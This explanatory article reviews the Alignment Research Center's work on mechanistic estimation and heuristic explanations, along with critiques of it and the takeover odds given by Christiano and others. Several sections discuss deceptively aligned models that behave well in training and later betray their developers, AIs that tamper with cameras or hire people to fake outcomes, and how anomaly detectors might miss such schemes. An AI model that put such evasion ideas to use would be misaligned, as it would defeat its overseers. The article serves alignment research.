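ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle (MSP). In its first form, it holds that every network architecture has an estimator, and that for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, at most about as long as the weights themselves, with which the estimator meets three conditions. For any whole number N,

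- the estimator takes at most about as long as running the network on N random inputs;
- its squared error is no larger than one would expect from averaging those N outputs;
- it is mechanistic, a word that ARC has not formally defined.

The explanation is a string of bits for the estimator to use. It does not have to make sense to a person, and it could be as large and as hard to understand as the network.

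This first form has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. Neyman and colleagues closed it by giving the network two inputs, a context c and a random input x. The estimator must now estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and there are too many contexts for a short explanation to list every answer. With G for the estimator, M for the network, θ for its weights, π for the explanation and ε² = 1/N, the condition on the error becomes

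E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the squared error of random sampling, averaged over contexts.

Knowing that an explanation exists is of little use if nobody can find it, so a stronger version of the claim is that every training algorithm has a matching algorithm that tracks the training and builds the explanation in about the same time. Neyman and colleagues thought this would be well worth it to avoid a catastrophe, even if it doubled the cost of training.

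They believe the principle because sampling searches blindly, and an algorithm given information about where to look should do no worse. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, a crude calculation predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, and the true figure is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If the difference arises because gates share inputs, the explanation can describe the resulting correlations. For example, "x₁ and x₂, and also x₂ and x₃" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but a calculation that ignores the repeated x₂ gives 1/16. Alternatively, perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. No structure explains the 49% in that case, but the explanation can state that the other 90 bits don't matter, so the estimator only has to check 1,024 combinations.

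The second case also shows why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator would be only slightly more accurate than a random sample. ARC expects a larger advantage on trained networks, which have much more structure to exploit.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

A mechanistic estimate may not rely on the assumption that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Michael Winer illustrated this rule in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) with the problem of estimating an average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Each number has the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number.

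Ordinary sampling picks m numbers, adds up their values and divides by m, on the assumption that the other numbers are like the chosen ones. A mechanistic estimator can instead presume that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value of one number doesn't help predict the value of another. It then estimates every unexamined value as zero, so it adds up the same m values but divides by 2³⁰. If 520 of 1,000 sampled numbers have the value +1 and 480 have −1, the sampling estimate is 0.04 and the mechanistic one is about 0.00000004.

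The mechanistic answer is much better in this case. If the values behave like coin flips, the true average is typically around 0.00003 in size, whereas an average over 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum grows hardly faster than the square root of the number of terms, which keeps the average close to zero. It doesn't imply that the values are independent, although Winer wrote that it would. ARC's argument doesn't depend on a proof of independence. If the presumption of independence is wrong, ARC expects that there is a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

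An estimator may choose at random which numbers to examine, but it may not generalise from samples, even about parts of the network. If two neurons fire together on 100 inputs, the estimator may not infer that they usually do. Winer sees this ban as useful against deceptive alignment, because the estimator never uses good behaviour on some inputs, by the whole model or any part of it, as evidence of good behaviour on others.

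### Wide networks with random weights

By late 2025 ARC had mechanistic methods that matched sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating the size of the region where randomly chosen half-spaces overlap. The first full result for networks with many layers came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of the transformer experiments.) Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number in the result, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero. In the paper's setup, the weights are random, the inputs follow a normal distribution, and every layer has the same width n. The algorithm takes the weights of a particular network and estimates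 its average output without running it.

The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, the method from ARC's 2022 paper. It starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and works through the network layer by layer. A matrix multiplication changes the cumulants by a simple rule, and the algorithm approximates the fixed function with a polynomial. It keeps only cumulants up to some order K, which each involve at most K activations. Cumulants of order three and above capture how the activations differ from a normal distribution.

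A naive version of this fails because it ignores the higher powers of every covariance. In a wide network, this is safe for two different neurons, whose covariance is typically about 1/√n. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so ignoring its higher powers leaves an error that doesn't shrink either. Wu and colleagues compute the terms in which a neuron appears more than once separately and more accurately. When K is odd, they also track one summary number from the next order. With these changes, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. When they removed both changes, the error stopped falling with width.

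To reach a mean squared error of about ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster. The proof applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial functions between the layers, and requires ε to be at most about 1/n.

Experiments at width 256, with the usual non-polynomial function, agreed with the theory. For the same error, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. On networks with eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, its error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, for which sampling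 is less accurate than guessing zero.

These figures count arithmetic operations. The current code is less efficient in running time, because small steps that add few operations take up most of the time. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the required error is very small. The inputs must also come from a distribution with a known formula. Wu and colleagues successfully used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspected the reason was that their guarantees no longer hold once training has changed the weights.

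In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), Hilton compared the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction, since every network is random before training. The inductive step would be to update the estimator as training adds structure, which he expected to be much harder. ARC has since extended its methods to other problems that involve averages of random products. It has also launched a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random MLPs.

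### Small trained networks

Even a very small trained network can be too hard to explain. In January 2026, Hilton presented the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC spent most of its time on the networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The version for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. Its output has a few linear pieces, and ARC checked each one. The explanation contains about 40 bits of surprise: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons in four of the regions, and 22 for two near-equalities, each accurate to one part in 2¹¹. Training plausibly needed about that much optimisation, so ARC considers this network fully understood. Checking every piece doesn't scale, because the number of pieces grows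 exponentially with the length of the list. For a 32-parameter network that handles three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work. ARC roughly matched sampling and more or less understood the network.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. They used this to design a network by hand that is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden neurons. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network, however, have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the errors in its approximations build up. ARC therefore had no mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that could compete with sampling. Hilton wrote that producing one would be a major research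 breakthrough, and offered it as an open challenge.

### What the full plan needs

Winer's essay for the Alignment Research Center, the newest post on ARC's blog as of mid-November 2026, describes how ARC hopes to align a powerful AI. Researchers would monitor training for new structure and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. They would then use the estimator to predict how often the model will cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan requires four ingredients, plus a fifth that Winer calls optional.

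The first is a set of mechanistic estimators that work for many kinds of computation. ARC has made the most progress here, though mainly on random instances.

ARC also needs tools that find structure during training and convert it into advice. Watching the training matters because most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the finished code except what it does. Winer's best guess is that advice should take the form of compression. For example, the game-playing system AlphaZero has millions of weights, but in principle a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed could reproduce all of them. That program would be very slow to run, so the advice might also include longer programs that run faster. ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and Winer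 wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

No formula gives the distribution of real data, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, so it has to be measured. Winer thinks sampling is acceptable for this purpose because the world has not been shaped to fool a model's developers, as the model itself may have been during training. The estimator would learn the distribution of inputs from samples but still analyse the model mechanistically. ARC has spent very little time on the details.

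The fourth ingredient is a mathematically defined score for how good an outcome is. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the plan. One difficulty is rewarding an AI for making the world better, as the user eventually judges it, rather than for influencing that judgement.

The optional ingredient is MAD, which was ARC's route from explanations back to ELK. Winer wrote that it would solve deceptive alignment if it worked, but that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. He could not say how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues were still optimistic, but MAD was mostly "on the back burner" while they tried to understand why models perform well.

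## Objections, replies and stated odds of success

Everything the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to do, including Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), depends on finding heuristic explanations. In October 2024 Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with a background in mathematics, wrote in a comment on ARC's overview of its programme that no result yet justified relying on them so heavily. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple rules) will lead to a theory of all physics. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without Wolfram being right, and Vaintrob felt the same way about ARC's ideas on independence.

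He expected people to understand networks by studying particular phenomena and finding suitable concepts for each. For example, he asked which independence assumption would describe how an image network handles the random texture of a cat's fur, and noted that ARC had no guess. He also pointed out that surprise accounting helps score an interpretation of a network but doesn't show how to find one.

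Hilton called this probably the best critique he had read since ARC began working on heuristic explanations, and said his answer did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the broadest version of ARC's bet, that explanations should be mathematical rather than stories people tell about a network. He was less attached to the narrower versions, and thought ARC had focused too much on the narrowest. He argued in part that existing interpretability research had rarely beaten simple baselines at practical tasks. Vaintrob replied that by this standard Darwin would have earned no credit until someone used his ideas to breed better crops.

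Vaintrob also questioned ARC's habit of assuming the worst. Some of the most useful assumptions in physics still hold after any small disturbance to the system, and he thought training could not quietly break such an assumption in a network. A theory built on such assumptions could be rigorous and still simpler than one that assumes nothing. He recommended that ARC keep aiming for interesting results about toy systems.

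ARC has since produced such results for random networks, but these networks haven't learned anything like the texture of fur. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) told a commenter that explaining the small trained networks in AlgZoo would be "a huge milestone". Vaintrob's main doubt therefore still applies to trained networks.

### Facts the weights cannot explain

David Matolcsi was a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had come to doubt the plan. In May 2025 he published three posts on the obstacles it faced. He warned that he might misrepresent some of ARC's views because he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking.

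His biggest worry was empirical regularities, which are facts a model has learned from data that can't be explained from its weights alone. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, so an explanation of the model has to assume that the two words go together. But if an explanation may assume any fact, it could also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, and then it would be useless for alignment.

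ARC did not plan to draw a sharp line between the two. It wanted a loss function that scored how important each thing was to explain, and a search that ran on a fixed share of the model's training compute. ARC hoped the search would explain everything that could hide deception before this compute ran out.

Matolcsi did not see how to write such a loss function. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory that connects them. By most measures, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search rewarded for finding the better one could use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't use. ARC could restrict the search to what the model itself understands, but Matolcsi doubted that this phrase means anything for a small network that finds the second-largest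 number in a list.

One of ARC's ideas for directing the search was to assume a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector, such as a weaker model with a lot of time to think. The search would work backwards from the detector's outputs to the relevant parts of the stronger model. Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, considers a similar case where the trusted system is an exhaustive search through possible chess games and the fast system a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, but he could not imagine how to match the network's neurons to parts of the exhaustive search.

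Explanations that appeal to goals are another difficulty. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying the shop has competent staff whose job is to stock them. An explanation of how an AI protects a diamond will probably need similar steps, because the world is full of people and other agents. But "the AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

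Xu answered that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody tells a language model to memorise that "Obama" follows "Barack" but to use a general idea of gravity to predict that a pear will fall. Gradient descent determines what the model memorises and what it derives by reducing the loss. If the search for explanations ran parallel to training, it would take as given only what the model takes as given. A deceptive model deceives on purpose, so its deception would not be among those facts, and the search would have to explain it.

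This did not persuade Matolcsi. Training favours simple models that predict well, and he saw nothing in this preference that rules out scheming. The search for explanations is harder, because it must reliably explain the scheming even where the scheming doesn't affect performance, while ignoring everything else that doesn't affect performance.

Hilton first suggested that ARC could aim for something more limited, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks, which he thought would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi asked for an example of a use that would avoid empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid them, if only because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The one exception they had found was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe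 on formally defined inputs, which they did not find compelling. He still thought it easier to work out what an explanation is first, but agreed that ARC should to some extent work on both problems in parallel.

### Explaining everything

In 2026 Christiano replied that the plan had changed. A year earlier, ARC had been willing to treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns in chess, as empirical regularities. He found this frightening in retrospect, because "the model tells the truth" could then count as a brute fact too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For example, if a chess model is 96.2% less likely to beat a certain opponent after losing its queen, ARC should be able to predict that figure from the computation more accurately than by playing a comparable number of games.

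ARC now writes its estimator as G_m(X|π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the computing budget. For a random network, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC wants a single π of roughly a trillion parameters, built up during training, that helps with any typical question about the network. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need another n bits of advice.

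Nobody then has to choose which behaviours to explain. The explanation records all the structure the model has learned and leaves any remaining unstructured detail to the estimator, which captures more of it as m increases. This removes Matolcsi's allocation problem for purely computational systems, at least in theory. It also makes the plan more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledged, and means that ARC can no longer blame an empirical regularity if it cannot explain a network that runs in a closed environment.

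The change also helps deal with goals inside the model. Christiano told another commenter that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. The explanation has to include the mechanisms by which trying to win leads to winning, so if a chess model decides to lose a game, the estimate of its chance of winning should fall.

Real data remain a problem for later. Like Winer, Christiano would have a separate learner gather facts about the world from data, including facts about tools such as a calculator, and the explanation would take these facts as given. The learner would prefer simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model's weights, but the claim "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the learner should not adopt it. It is still unclear which facts the learner should spend its effort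 on. Christiano suggested learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's loss, which he thought would cover at least everything the model could have learned. ARC cannot test this until it can explain networks in closed environments.

The new plan also leaves the problem of other agents unresolved. If the vault's AI builds a second AI to do the job, Christiano agreed that ARC's methods would not guarantee that the second one is aligned. ARC would offer its techniques to automated researchers just as it would to human ones. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with Christiano's update.

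All of this assumes that the explanations exist. Matolcsi doubted the no-coincidence principle, and his most worrying example was the Hadamard conjecture. It holds that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their positions. If pairs of rows are treated as independent, the expected number of 20-by-20 grids of this kind is about 2⁻⁷⁶, yet they exist. Algebraic constructions account for that size and many others, but ARC's researchers could find no simple argument that covers every multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true. The no-coincidence principle therefore committed ARC to believing that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody had found. A proof alone would not settle the matter in ARC's favour, because it might be long and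 not provide a simple explanation.

### Anomalies and schemers

Matolcsi's objections to MAD start with false alarms, a problem Christiano had described in 2022. MAD could flag an honest defence of the diamond just because the defence is unfamiliar. Others at ARC agreed that outlandish cases, such as swarms of nanobots fighting over the diamond, would cause false alarms. Matolcsi feared that an unfamiliar type of drill would be enough, but said the disagreement might not even be meaningful, because nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

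ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If one undoes half of an honest AI's actions, the thief may escape with the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If one undoes half of a tampering AI's actions, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty stand. Matolcsi thought this was clever but found two cases where it seems to fail:

- An AI can hire people to tamper with the cameras. Undoing part of the hiring will probably make the whole scheme either work or fail, without making the cameras disagree.
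- A robber may attack the cameras while an honest AI defends them. Undoing half of the defence makes the cameras disagree, so the test flags the honest AI.

ARC had no solution to the robber's attack on the cameras. In the case of the hired people, it hoped to delete parts of the explanation, such as the step in which they tamper with one particular camera, instead of deleting actions. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence of the diamond also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and he had no idea whether the predicted footage would still make sense if that fact were deleted.

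He also doubted that MAD would catch a deceptively aligned model. Such a model always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, which explains both its good behavior in training and its later betrayal of its developers. Christiano had hoped in 2022 to detect a change of strategy, but a model described this way never changes its strategy. A narrower description of why the model behaves well in training might let MAD catch the betrayal, but it would also cause more false alarms.

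The experimental evidence is mixed, and concerns much simpler detectors than ARC has in mind. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a study from the research group EleutherAI, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer questions correctly when the prompt named a character from one group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named a character from another. The researchers trained detectors on the models' internal activity during correct answers to easy questions, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the faulty reasoning on harder questions with new names.

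The study scored each detector by how often it ranked a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On Llama, the average across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five arithmetic tasks, but between 0.42 and 0.53 for five other tasks. In some of those other five, Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. But it had learned the rule for judging the sentiment of a text, and the average for that task was still only 0.53. No detector worked across all models and tasks. A detector catching a betrayal the first time it happens would have seen only trusted examples beforehand. The best detector tested under that condition averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama.

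Johnston and colleagues looked for statistical outliers in activations and did not use explanations. Their results show that an unusual reason does not always leave an obvious statistical trace, but they are weak evidence about whether ARC's version of MAD could work. There is no such version to test, and Winer wrote in his 2026 ARC essay that nobody had provided serious evidence for the idea. Christiano said the idea had been neglected because the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all.

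### What counts as aligned

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that even a complete explanation of a model's computation would not determine which of its features matter for alignment, because alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the facts that make the difference may lie outside the model. To judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, for example, one has to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken and whether the employee could have asked. The commenter accepted that a complete explanation could help check narrower properties, such as whether a system takes irreversible actions without confirmation.

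Christiano partly answers this in replies to other readers, where he suggests asking the estimator how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong to people who investigated it. The investigators' judgement is then the standard, and the explanation only has to predict it. This fails if an AI takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal. To cover that case, ARC would have to refer to the hidden causes of what people observe, such as the diamond itself, which is the original ELK problem. Christiano had some thoughts on how to do this, but called them "far from a complete story".

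Winer's plan incorporates much of the commenter's point, since choosing what to reward is a separate part of the plan. He favours an AI that follows the user's current preferences and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement. He expected it to be years before ARC could test such ideas.

### The odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026, with Hilton as vice-president of research. In September he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Patel (2026) interviewed him in November for *Paul Christiano*, in which he spoke as a private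 citizen. The table lists the main odds that he and others have given.

| Date | Whose estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | Christiano | ELK has a solution that works in the worst case | Perhaps 50% |
| May 2025 | ARC staff, according to Matolcsi | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | Usually 10–20% |
| May 2025 | Matolcsi | ARC's ambitious plans succeed | About 0% |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | Explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training | Under 50% |
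| Summer 2026 | Christiano | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete | About 10% |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | Existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI | 20–30% |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within three years | 15% |
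| 16 November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence within one year, if developers do not slow down | About one in three |
| 16 November 2026 | Christiano | AI takeover within one year | Closer to 10% than to 1% |

Matolcsi did not adjust his figure for possible overconfidence. He explained that with so much at stake, even a small adjustment would have obliged him to keep working at ARC. The 10% estimate from 2026 has a deadline and a more exact definition of success than the 10–20% estimate from 2025, so the difference between them doesn't show that ARC has become more pessimistic.

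Under that definition, ARC must find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. It must also separate what a model has learned about real data from how the model computes, and use the explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. The definition doesn't include ELK or MAD. Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, and his doubts are mainly about finding them. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them the same way, and he hopes gradient descent can likewise be used to explain what it finds.

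He considers existing methods to have broken down when developers can no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. New methods or an agreement not to build such systems could still prevent a takeover after that point, and a takeover could also happen earlier if developers applied workable methods badly.

Christiano estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce takeover risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If this whole reduction of 0.4 percentage points came from adding 10 points to the chance of success, success would cut the risk by 4 points, to 16%. That seems modest for something he expects to cut the risk "by a lot". But others might succeed without ARC's current work, so the work might add less to the chance of success. If it adds 5 points, success would cut the risk by 8 points, and if it adds 2, success would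 have to remove the whole 20%. He also counted some smaller benefits in the 0.4 points, so success would cut the risk by somewhat less in each case.

ARC's 10% estimate depends on finishing in time, and if there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, it may have very little time left. Christiano argues for starting now because time gained later by slowing AI development would probably amount to months or years, and urgent threats would take up much of people's attention. ARC is also hiring someone to automate as much of its own research as possible. Christiano thought that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return, or roughly between early and mid-2027.
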